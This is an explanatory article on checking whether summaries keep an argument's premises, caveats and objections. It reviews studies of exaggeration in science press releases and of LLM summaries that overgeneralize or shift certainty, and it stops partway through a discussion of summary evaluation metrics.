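# How to check whether a simplified explanation keeps the logical structure of the original argument

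## What has to survive when an argument is simplified?

Most people encounter an argument in shortened form, such as a paper's abstract or a chatbot's summary of a long document, and form a view without going back to the original. The short version may mislead them by stating something false. Even if every sentence is accurate, it may mislead them by leaving out a premise, condition or objection that the reasoning depended on. Informal logic, the study of reasoning in ordinary language, provides the terms for describing the parts of an argument. Research on automatic summarization provides most of the ways to measure what a summary keeps.

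### The parts of an argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. The step from the premises to the conclusion is the inference. Suppose that a village water committee puts up a notice with this content:

- **P1:** If the filter is changed monthly and the intake is free of algae, the water is safe to drink.
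- **P2:** The filter is changed monthly.
- **P3:** The intake was clear at the last inspection.
- **Conclusion:** The water is safe.
- **Caveat:** Lead was not tested for.
- **Objection:** One villager points out that algae can return between inspections. (The committee gives no reply.)

P1, P2 and P3 are linked premises, which means they support the conclusion only together. Without P2, the rule in P1 no longer applies to this water. If the committee had added that nobody in the village has fallen ill from the water in ten years, that would be a convergent premise, because it would support the conclusion even if the other three were false.

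In plain cases like this one, losing a linked premise breaks the support. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, warns against making that a rule. In his counterexample, someone takes the argument that Mars has no life because its atmosphere is stable, and adds the false premise that Mars is an asteroid. Removing the false premise does not weaken the argument. He also thinks that for some arguments there is no fact of the matter about whether the premises are linked or convergent. So a person checking a summary has to look at how each deletion affects the argument, and not rely only on whether the premises are labelled linked or convergent.

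The notice also depends on an implicit premise. P3 describes the intake on the day of the inspection, while P1 requires an intake free of algae now, so the argument must assume that the intake had no algae that day and has had none since. Arguments often have such gaps, and there is usually more than one way to fill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a common guide, the principle of charity, which favours the reading that makes the argument most credible. Often that means supplying the weakest premise that will connect the stated premises to the conclusion.

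A statement attacks another statement or an inference when it counts against it. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically extracts premises, conclusions and their relations from text. It illustrates both kinds of attack with the argument that the lawn is wet and therefore it rained. The reply "The lawn isn't wet at all" attacks the premise. The reply that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts the premise but attacks the inference that it rained. In the water notice, proof that somebody forged the maintenance log would attack P2. The villager's objection does not dispute P3 but attacks the inference from the last inspection to today.

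The remaining line, about lead, is a caveat, which is a statement that limits a claim's scope, certainty or conditions. It doesn't contradict P2 or P3, but it does limit the conclusion.

### Toulmin's qualifier and conditions of rebuttal

The idea that a claim comes with limits owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin thought the traditional layout of two premises and a conclusion had too few categories, so he modeled a richer one on the law courts. A person who makes a claim can expect the question "What have you got to go on?" and answers it with data. They answer the next question, "How do you get there?", with a warrant, a general statement that authorizes the step from data to claim. Some warrants justify a conclusion outright, while others justify it only with a modal qualifier such as "probably" or "presumably", and subject to conditions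 of exception or rebuttal.

Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates all six elements with Toulmin's own example. Harry was born in Bermuda (datum). A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject (warrant), as the nationality statutes provide (backing). So, presumably (qualifier), Harry is a British subject (claim), unless his parents were aliens or he has become a naturalized American (rebuttal). "Rebuttal" here means an exception to the warrant, whereas Pirozelli and colleagues use it to mean a direct attack on a statement.

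In this layout, the water notice has P2 and P3 as its data and P1 as its warrant. It gives no backing for the warrant, such as some years of laboratory results. It also states no qualifier, although its reasons support nothing stronger than "presumably". The caveat about lead is a possible rebuttal that the committee has not ruled out. Toulmin distinguished facts that create a presumption from facts that protect one. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates the presumption that he is British, and the fact that his parents were not aliens protects it by removing one possible exception. A clean lead test would protect the committee's conclusion in the same way, but there has been no such test.

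How much the caveat matters depends on how strictly the committee means P1. If the premises of a deductively valid argument are true, the conclusion must be true, and adding another premise can't change that. So if P1 is a strict rule, water that meets both conditions is safe even if it contains lead, and the caveat can only be a reason to doubt P1. If P1 is a rule of thumb, the argument is defeasible, which means new information can remove the support for the conclusion even though every premise is still true. The caveat fits the rule of thumb much better, and Toulmin held that most practical arguments are defeasible. A summarizer who keeps the premises and the conclusion but drops the caveat therefore makes a presumptive conclusion look proven.

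### Seven errors in a short summary

This summary keeps the notice's logical structure. "The water is safe if the filter is changed monthly and the intake is free of algae. The filter is changed monthly and the intake was clear at the last inspection, so the water is safe. Nobody tested for lead, and one villager objects that algae can return between inspections." Each row below rewrites only one of these three sentences.

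| Error | Rewritten sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped linked premise | "The intake was clear at the last inspection, so the water is safe." | The conclusion no longer follows |
| Dropped condition | "The water is safe if the filter is changed monthly." | The rule now covers water with algae in it |
| Dropped caveat | "One villager objects that algae can return between inspections." | "Safe" seems to include safe from lead |
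| Raised certainty | "The filter is changed monthly and the intake was clear at the last inspection, so the water is certainly safe." | A presumption becomes a certainty |
| Widened scope | "The filter is changed monthly and the intake was clear at the last inspection, so filtered water is safe." | A claim about one supply becomes a claim about a whole category |
| Reversed inference | "The water is safe, so the filter must be changed monthly and the intake must be clear." | The conclusion becomes a premise, and nothing supports it |
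| Dropped objection | "Nobody tested for lead." | An open doubt about the inspection disappears |

All seven change what a reader is entitled to conclude. Without the filter premise, a careful reader is entitled to conclude less than the committee's argument supported. With the caveat gone, the certainty raised or the scope widened, the reader seems entitled to conclude more. The dropped condition is easy to miss because the notice asserts both conditions, so the verdict on this week's water stays the same. The shortened rule can still do harm later, if a reader who remembers it sees algae at the intake and drinks the water anyway.

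A simplification can also replace an inference rather than reverse it. "The water is safe because the committee inspects it" keeps the conclusion but bases it on the committee's diligence instead of the original reasoning. A reader who came to distrust the committee would then reject the conclusion, even though the original reasons, the filter and the intake, might still support it.

The effect of dropping an objection depends on whether the source answers it. This one was unanswered, so dropping it removes a reason to doubt the conclusion. If the committee had answered it, say with an inspection that same morning, a reader of the shorter version would reach the same conclusion with the same confidence. The shorter version would still be incomplete in the view of the logician Ralph Johnson, as reported in the encyclopedia's entry on informal logic. Johnson treats premises and conclusion as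 only the core of an argument, and thinks a full argument must also deal with objections and rival positions.

### Faithfulness, factuality and coverage

Research on summarization distinguishes three properties that people might mean by "accurate". Faithfulness is whether the source supports the summary's claims. Factuality is whether those claims are true. Coverage, sometimes called completeness, is how much of the source's important content the summary includes.

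Either of the first two can hold without the other. If somebody did forge the maintenance log, a faithful summary of the notice repeats a falsehood. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the opposite case. A model summarizing a news article about a London mayoral election added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. They found no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate such additions, but they accept them when they are true and improve the summary. There is more reason to be strict with arguments. A summarizer who adds that a laboratory has since found no lead may be right, but readers will credit the committee with a stronger case than it made.

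Most losses that go unnoticed are failures of coverage. Three of the seven rewritten summaries each omit the filter premise, the caveat or the objection, but everything they state is in the notice. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no text to inspect, and that a summary can be fully supported by the source while lacking a qualification or condition that the source's meaning depends on. Entailment-based metrics estimate whether the source makes each summary sentence true, so they check only the sentences that are present. The other four summaries contain wrong wording that a faithfulness check could catch.

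Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, measured how far a summary's faithfulness and completeness can diverge. Human annotators checked each summary sentence against the source, and separately checked how many of the source's key facts a reader could infer from the summary. The most faithful of eight systems on English texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a model from 2024), scored 89 out of 100 for faithfulness and 53 for completeness. A short text cannot hold every key fact, so the low completeness score is not in itself a fault. The score also depends on which facts count as key. The researchers' lists of important content include counterarguments for news and interviews but not for medical literature or government reports, and none of the six lists has a category for caveats.

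Checking a summary against even a good list of key facts gives every item equal weight. A summary that keeps four of the notice's first five statements covers 80% of them whichever one is missing, but losing P2 breaks the argument, while losing the caveat leaves it intact but overstated. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) gets closer to the structure by scoring coverage separately for each role a passage plays in an argument, such as reason or conclusion. It also records whether a fact is missing from the summary or misrepresented in it.

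### Which omissions are permissible

Much of what a summary leaves out was never part of the argument. Logicians who set out an argument for evaluation begin by discarding digressions and repetition. In the Canadian legal opinions that Elaraby and Litman used, sentences with a role in the argument make up less than 8% of the text but about two-thirds of the reference summaries. Scientific articles are harder to shorten. In the same researchers' set of computer graphics papers, such sentences make up 74% of the text, so a summarizer has to cut parts of the argument itself.

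A cut passes a working test if the conclusion still follows from what remains, with the same strength and scope. The inspector's name and the make of the filter can go, but P2 has to stay because the conclusion does not follow without it. The caveat about lead also has to stay. Without it the conclusion still follows but seems to cover a danger that nobody checked, which is why the test includes scope. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), which describes a dataset of biased news, gives a similar example of an article that reports that clinical trials found a drug effective but leaves out that the trial lasted two weeks, had 30 participants and was funded by the manufacturer.

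"What remains" has to include the premises readers will supply. "The filter is changed monthly and the intake was clear, so the water is safe" omits P1, but most readers will supply something close to it. The omission is harmless if they supply the committee's rule, but risky if they supply a looser one.

Strength is hard to judge when a conclusion rests on several independent arguments. Hitchcock describes an unresolved dispute over whether such arguments add up. The philosopher John Pollock doubted that they do, and took the conclusion to be only as well justified as the strongest argument makes it. Selinger has proposed a formula on which they do add up. It scores acceptability from 0 to 1, with ½ as neutral, and combines two arguments of strength *x* and *y* as 2*x* + 2*y* − 2*xy* − 1, so two arguments worth ¾ each give ⅞ together. Dropping one of these two would lower the support to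 ¾ under Selinger's formula, but would not weaken it on Pollock's view. A summarizer who drops an argument can at least use a phrase such as "among other reasons" to show readers that there were more.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, judge omissions by their effect on an audience. They study news previews, each a headline with its picture. Language models wrote down what a reader would gather from the preview alone and then from the whole article, and the study counted a preview as misleading if the two interpretations differed substantially. This method estimates what readers are likely to conclude, while the working test concerns what they are entitled to conclude. Even if a suspicious villager guessed that nobody had tested for lead, the summary without the caveat would still be defective. The study also weakens the excuse that there was no room for a caveat. It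 allowed a corrected headline at most three extra words, the length of "Lead not tested", and kept thousands of examples in which such a correction removed the misleading impression.

### When the original argument is bad

A summary should be judged by whether it preserves the original reasoning, not by whether the argument in it is sound (valid, with true premises). Suppose a summarizer changes "the intake was clear at the last inspection" to "the intake is free of algae". The premises now fit together exactly, the implicit premise is gone, and the villager's objection no longer applies. If the intake is in fact free of algae, the new argument may be sound, but it is not the committee's argument, and a reader who wants to know how well the committee reasons can no longer see its weakest step. Hitchcock similarly holds that, when evaluating an argument, a doubtful premise should be kept and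 marked as doubtful, because deleting it can affect the strength of support differently from marking it. If the original reasoning is poor, a summary that preserves it will be poor in the same place, and a summarizer who sees the flaw can add a comment in their own name.

The standard also depends on what a summary is for, since some summaries aren't meant to pass on the reasoning. A sign on the village tap that reads "Safe to drink. Not tested for lead" leaves out all the committee's premises, but it gives a walker with an empty bottle the verdict and its limit, which is what the walker needs. A councillor deciding whether to pay for a lead test or for more frequent inspections also needs the premises and the villager's objection. "Safe to drink" alone would not be enough for either of them, because both need to know that the water wasn't tested for lead.

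## How often do simplified versions drop caveats or overstate certainty?

Simplified versions often drop caveats or overstate certainty. The studies below report rates from a few percent to about three quarters, partly because they differ in what they count as a change. The oldest evidence is about human writers, mostly press officers and journalists who cover health research.

### Press releases and science news

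*Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009) compared 23 press releases about genetic research on cancer, smoking and obesity with 71 news stories on the same research. Two thirds of the claims in the press releases stated cause and effect at least as firmly as the news did, so journalists often had not added the strong wording. But the study did not compare the press releases with the journal articles, so it could not show whether press officers had added it.

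In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the journal articles they covered. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration, and counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went beyond anything in the article. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale, from no statement, through "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", to the claim that wine increases cancer risk.

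| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim from correlational research | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claim about humans from animal or cell research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Each row covers only the relevant press releases. The row on causal claims, for example, covers the 182 about correlational research. The coders agreed 91% of the time. The last two columns suggest that most exaggeration in the news starts in the press release, but the study is correlational, and a scientist who oversells a finding to the press office may also oversell it to reporters. A later analysis by Brechman's team, described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Distortions in Genetic Research News* (2010), traced the main problem instead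 to the step between press release and news story.

Press releases from journals exaggerate less often than those from universities. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner's group applied the same coding to 534 press releases from journals such as the *Lancet* and *Nature*, and found exaggerated advice in 23% and exaggerated causal claims in 21%.

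In the two sets of press releases combined, only 14% of those on correlational research included a caveat about cause, such as a warning that more research is needed to show whether vitamin D directly prevents bowel cancer. The count didn't cover the original articles, so this figure doesn't show how often press releases dropped a caveat. When a press release included one, slightly more than half of the resulting news stories left it out. The other 46% had a caveat, compared with only 10% of stories based on press releases without one.

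Of the press releases with a causal caveat, 63% led to news stories, compared with 47% of those without. These figures don't support the fear of losing coverage that may lead press officers to leave caveats out. Sumner and colleagues also found no link between caveats and exaggeration. A text can include a proper caveat and still overstate its main claim, so a checker has to look for both missing caveats and overstated claims.

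These figures come from 2011, and practice may have changed since. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported an improvement. In a narrower field, *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (2026) reported that 39 of 61 press releases on chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated head injury, used stronger causal language than the paper's abstract. This comparison uses the average strength of the causal terms in each text, which can depend on only one or two terms. One press release rated as severe spin contained a single causal term, and its abstract contained two.

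### Changes in both directions

Sumner's group looked only for exaggeration, but Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, also counted understatement. They took 800 findings from papers in medicine, biology, psychology and computer science, and paired each with a matching sentence from a news article or tweet. Annotators with a degree in the field or a related one labelled the causal relation in each sentence, rated the sentence's certainty on a four-point scale, and judged which sentence in each pair was more general.

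One of their examples shows why it helps to check these properties separately. A paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The public version suggested that parents who talk to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. This broadened "fathers" to "parents" and turned a correlation into a cause, but the word "could" made the claim less certain than the original.

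The causal relation differed in 54% of the pairs and the certainty in 60%, and the public version was more general in 49%. Certainty rose in about 33% of the pairs and fell in about 27%. Collapsing the four-point scale into "certain" and "uncertain" removes this tendency toward greater certainty, with 13% of uncertain findings reported as certain and 15% of certain findings reported as uncertain. The tendency toward more general claims is clearer. News articles were more general than the paper in 42.5% of cases and less general in 28.5%, while tweets were more general in 67.4% and less general in 16.5%.

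Some of this movement is probably noise, because agreement between annotators was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.2 on all three labels. Annotators rated the certainty of each sentence on its own, so a difference between two people's standards can look like a difference between two texts. Wührl and colleagues gave more weight to annotators who seemed reliable, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Random disagreement produces both rises and falls, so the 60% total is probably too high, though the direction in which the changes lean is easier to trust.

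### Broader conclusions in summaries by language models

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) asked whether summaries by large language models (LLMs) draw broader conclusions than their sources. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including DeepSeek and versions of ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA. Of these, 4,300 covered abstracts from leading medical and multidisciplinary journals, and 600 covered full medical articles.

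They coded a text as generalized if its statement of results contained at least one of these:

- a generic, which is a claim about a whole category without a quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would have tied it to the people studied
- a recommendation, for example that doctors should offer a treatment

Any other conclusion counted as restricted. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, checked 100 of them, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. People agree about tense and quantifiers much more easily than about certainty. But the coding covers only the form of the conclusion, so a summary that keeps the past tense but drops the paper's main caveat still counts as restricted.

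The most quoted result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Each figure is the difference between how many summaries had a generalized conclusion and how many of the original texts did. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion, compared with 93 of the summaries LLaMA 3.3 wrote when prompted for accuracy, a difference of 73. The table gives this difference for four models under three prompts: a plain request, a request to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

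| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Not every model had the problem. Summaries by GPT-3.5 and by all three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

A broader conclusion can leave out important details. One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 produced the broader conclusion that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Other changes are smaller, such as from "did not result in" to "does not increase", and many readers would miss them.

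For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, which medical experts write for other experts. These expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained a generalized conclusion. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did differ significantly from the articles, and their odds of containing a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If half of the expert summaries had been generalized, that ratio would mean about 83% of the model summaries were, not five times as many. The comparison left out Claude, the model family that did best on abstracts. It also set a demanding human standard, since press officers promoting a finding might have done worse than the Journal Watch experts.

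A conclusion broader than the source's may still be true. Peters and Chin-Yee compared conclusions with the source and did not judge whether the evidence justified the wider claim. Utrecht University's press release about their study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, a stronger claim than the paper makes.

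### Certainty distortion

Scope and certainty can come apart in model summaries too. Many of the broader conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee flagged still contained words such as "may" or "suggests". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty directly. They use "certainty distortion" for a change in how confidently a text expresses a claim when a model rewrites it and is supposed to keep the meaning. Let *c* be the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1. For each pair of texts,

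δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

The rate of certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It splits into the share in which certainty rose (δ > 0) and the share in which it fell (δ < 0).

Since nobody can read *c* off a page, the researchers estimated δ by comparing the two texts directly:

1. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the texts as "Text A" and "Text B", without learning which is the original.
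2. It reasons about what signals certainty in each, then picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. The researchers swap the two texts and ask again, because LLM judges can favour a text for its position.
4. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the milder one counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as unchanged.

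To check the judge, 129 people compared the certainty of 240 pairs. They agreed only weakly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25), so there was no firm human answer to test against. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the judge with the average human rating and found a rank correlation of 0.47. A typical annotator's correlation with the average of the others was 0.34, which suggests that the judge approximates the average reader somewhat better than one randomly chosen person would. The judge is good enough for comparing rates over hundreds of pairs, but not reliable enough for judging a single sentence.

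The total rate also depends on the line between "no difference" and "slightly more certain", which is hard to draw, since any nonzero δ counts. Three of the researchers labelled 150 pairs they had constructed to show higher, lower or equal certainty. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74 for the pairs with a real shift and 0.22 for the equal ones. Part of the drop may come from how kappa is calculated, because it tends to fall when nearly all the items belong in one category.

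The main experiment used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. Models paraphrased both kinds, rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of the *New York Times*, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
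|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

In a typical radiology example, the original sentence is "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size", meaning the heart looks to be at the upper end of normal. One model paraphrased this as "The heart is a normal size." In the news-style rewrites, Claude and Gemini often dropped hedges and used stronger verbs such as "discovered".

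Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. This could be partly because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than weaker, so the researchers compared equally large groups of low-certainty and high-certainty sentences. On the scientific sentences, four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the low-certainty group and lowered it in 20% to 50% of the high-certainty group, which suggests that the available room does not fully explain the imbalance. Llama 3.3 was an exception on radiology, lowering certainty more often than it raised it.

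Belem and colleagues also ran the same judge on news sentences that people had written about the same scientific findings. It found a change in 23.9% of them, against 44% to 75% for the models. The journalists had other goals and more context than the models, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. The 23.9% is also far below the 60% from Wührl and colleagues, who drew their pairs from the same collection. Their sample was different and included tweets, but method probably explains much of the gap. One team compared separate ratings of the two sentences, while the other asked for a single side-by-side judgment and offered "no clear difference" as an answer. It is therefore safer to compare rates within a study than across studies.

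### Larger models and longer texts

The newest models in these studies are the larger ones that Belem and colleagues tested on news-style rewriting. GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Within the Claude and Gemini families, the larger models changed certainty less often than the smallest, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4-nano.

The models differed more in the direction of their changes than in how often they made them. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty in 50% of cases and lowered it in 20%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in 24%. GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it, in 31% of cases compared with 15%. A lean toward greater certainty is therefore common among these models but not universal. All three companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

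The team also tested whole documents, using 500 academic abstracts and the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. For these, the judge first matches each claim in the source with its counterpart in the rewrite. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims from abstracts, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. In radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of matched claims. The researchers call these results initial evidence because they have not yet validated the matching step against human judgments.

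The lower rates do not show that longer texts are safer, because a comparison of matched claims can miss the loss of a caveat that had its own sentence. If a summary of the water notice left out the sentence about lead but kept "the water is safe" word for word, the comparison would show no change in certainty.

Nobody has established why models do this. One idea is that a model strengthens the claims it treats as true and weakens the others. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models about each claim, and found no meaningful correlation between the answers and the changes in certainty. They also suggest, without testing either possibility, that models may pick up the habits of science journalism from their training text, or that later training on human preferences may reward answers that sound decisive.

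### Five paraphrases in a row

A text is often rewritten more than once, for example from an article to a summary to an email about the summary. Belem and colleagues simulated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original sentence.

With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. Certainty kept rising in radiology sentences, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised it in 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. The share of sentences with lowered certainty stayed roughly flat for every model, so the decreases did not offset the increases.

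The researchers suggest that hedging may have weakened more in the radiology sentences partly because each new paraphrase had more hedges left to weaken. The radiology sentences contained 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. The experiment had no human baseline, and a chain of human writers given the same instructions might also weaken the hedges.

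Someone checking a summary should compare it with the original source, not the previous version, because each version in a chain can look like a fair paraphrase of the one before it even when the last one misstates the original.

### Do prompts and temperature help?

The two main studies of models tried similar remedies and got different results. When Peters and Chin-Yee instructed models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion rose by a factor of 1.90. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved under the same prompt. They speculate that the instruction works like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The prompt may also have failed to help because it doesn't mention scope or tense, and most people wouldn't call "the drug lowers blood pressure" an inaccuracy. That wouldn't explain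 why the prompt made the results worse.

Belem and colleagues successively added three instructions to their prompts: preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and preserve the certainty. With all three, the share of rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty nearly equally common. Naming the property to preserve therefore seems to help, at least for these models. But about 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty, and a balance across many rewrites doesn't help a reader who has only one. The researchers suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that alter the certainty.

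The studies seem to contradict each other on temperature, the setting that controls how often a language model picks a less likely next word. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they suggest using 0 for high-stakes work. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20% compared with temperature 1, mostly by raising certainty further.

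The two studies measured different things. Suppose a paper says "the filter removed bacteria" and the summary says "the filter removes bacteria". Peters and Chin-Yee would count the summary as generalized, but a judge rating certainty might see no difference. If the paper instead says "the filter may remove bacteria" and the summary drops the "may", the summary is clearly more certain, but Peters and Chin-Yee would code no change because the original was already in the present tense. One team also had mostly older models summarize abstracts, while the other had newer models rewrite single sentences.

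Both results could be right. Greedy decoding doesn't favor caution. It produces a model's most probable wording every time, and that wording might be restrained in tense but still express strong certainty. This is only a guess until someone applies both measures to the same outputs. In a related study, *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to choose labels such as "likely" or "very unlikely" for numerical predictions. Higher temperatures slightly improved the match between words and numbers, but made the models much less consistent. On present evidence, a low temperature makes summaries more repeatable but can't be relied on to make them more faithful.

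### Rewriting that changes what a text argues

A rewrite can also change the position a text takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among those without access.

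This doesn't show that the chatbot talked people out of their opinions, because participants were randomly given access to the chatbot but chose how much to use it. People without a firm view may have been more willing to let it write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway.

The second experiment used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models the same drafts and feedback. This is better evidence about cause, because nobody's choice to use a model could affect the comparison. They then used a program to represent each version as a point, with texts of similar meaning close together. The students' revisions moved their essays slightly in various directions, while the models moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only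 for grammar corrections.

Distance on such a map shows that the content has shifted, but not whether a premise or a conclusion has changed. The paper gives individual examples of such changes but no rate. In one, a student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A Claude Haiku model, instructed to fix the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The model dropped "perhaps" and reversed the premise, which now counts against the conclusion it is supposed to support. In another example, GPT-5-mini replaced a student's list of four objections with an admission that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation.

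### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If many authors now edit with language models, published writing might show the effect. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) covers 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025, and compares abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" hardly changed.

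Jang and colleagues argue that this pattern fits editing by language models, because a change in research norms should have increased the assertive words as well. That argument is only suggestive, since authors can hedge less without using more assertive words. The study also doesn't identify which abstracts a model had edited, and topics changed over the same years. It doesn't compare abstracts with the full papers either, so fewer hedges could mean more overstatement or firmer results.

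A rough calculation also suggests that model editing may not fully explain the drop in hedging. The paper cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Suppose the same share applied to the later abstracts here and all the other authors hedged as much as before. Even if the modified abstracts contained no hedging words, the average would fall only to about 1.46 per 1,000 words, slightly above the observed 1.45. So either models had edited a much larger share of these abstracts, which is possible for machine learning abstracts by 2025, or authors who wrote without models had also begun to hedge less.

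## What do standard accuracy metrics for summaries catch, and what do they miss?

Most researchers score summaries with general-purpose metrics that weren't designed for arguments. The oldest metrics compare a summary with one written by a person. Later ones compare it with the source, and most of these test for invented content, so a summary that has lost a premise or a caveat can still get a perfect score.

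### Word overlap and embedding similarity

ROUGE, a metric from 2004, counts how many of the words and word sequences in a human-written reference summary also appear in the summary being tested. Suppose the reference for the water committee's notice is "The filter is changed monthly and the intake was clear at the last inspection, so the water is safe," and a model writes "The water is safe, so the filter is changed monthly and the intake was clear at the last inspection." The model has turned the conclusion into a premise, but its sentence contains the same 19 words and 17 of the 18 pairs of adjacent words, so its ROUGE score is almost perfect.

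BERTScore, from 2019, doesn't require exact word matches. It compares words using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. It pairs each word of the summary with the most similar word in the reference, then averages the similarities. This gives credit for paraphrases, but changing one connective may change the average only slightly.

Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore normally uses the source text. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) points out that a summary can reflect the same choices as the reference summary and score well on ROUGE, yet still add details that the source lacks. The scores also correlate weakly with human ratings. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) compared metrics with expert ratings of four qualities, including consistency with the source. The average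 correlation was 0.23 for BERTScore and 0.22 for ROUGE when each article had 11 reference summaries, and about 0.12 for both when each had only one, as in most datasets.

### Entailment and question answering

Entailment metrics do without the reference and test each summary sentence against the source. FactCC (2020) gives a yes or no for each sentence. SummaC (2022) gives a score, in four steps:

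1. Split the source into chunks and the summary into sentences.
2. Estimate how strongly each chunk entails each sentence.
3. Keep the score of the best chunk for each sentence.
4. Average over the sentences.

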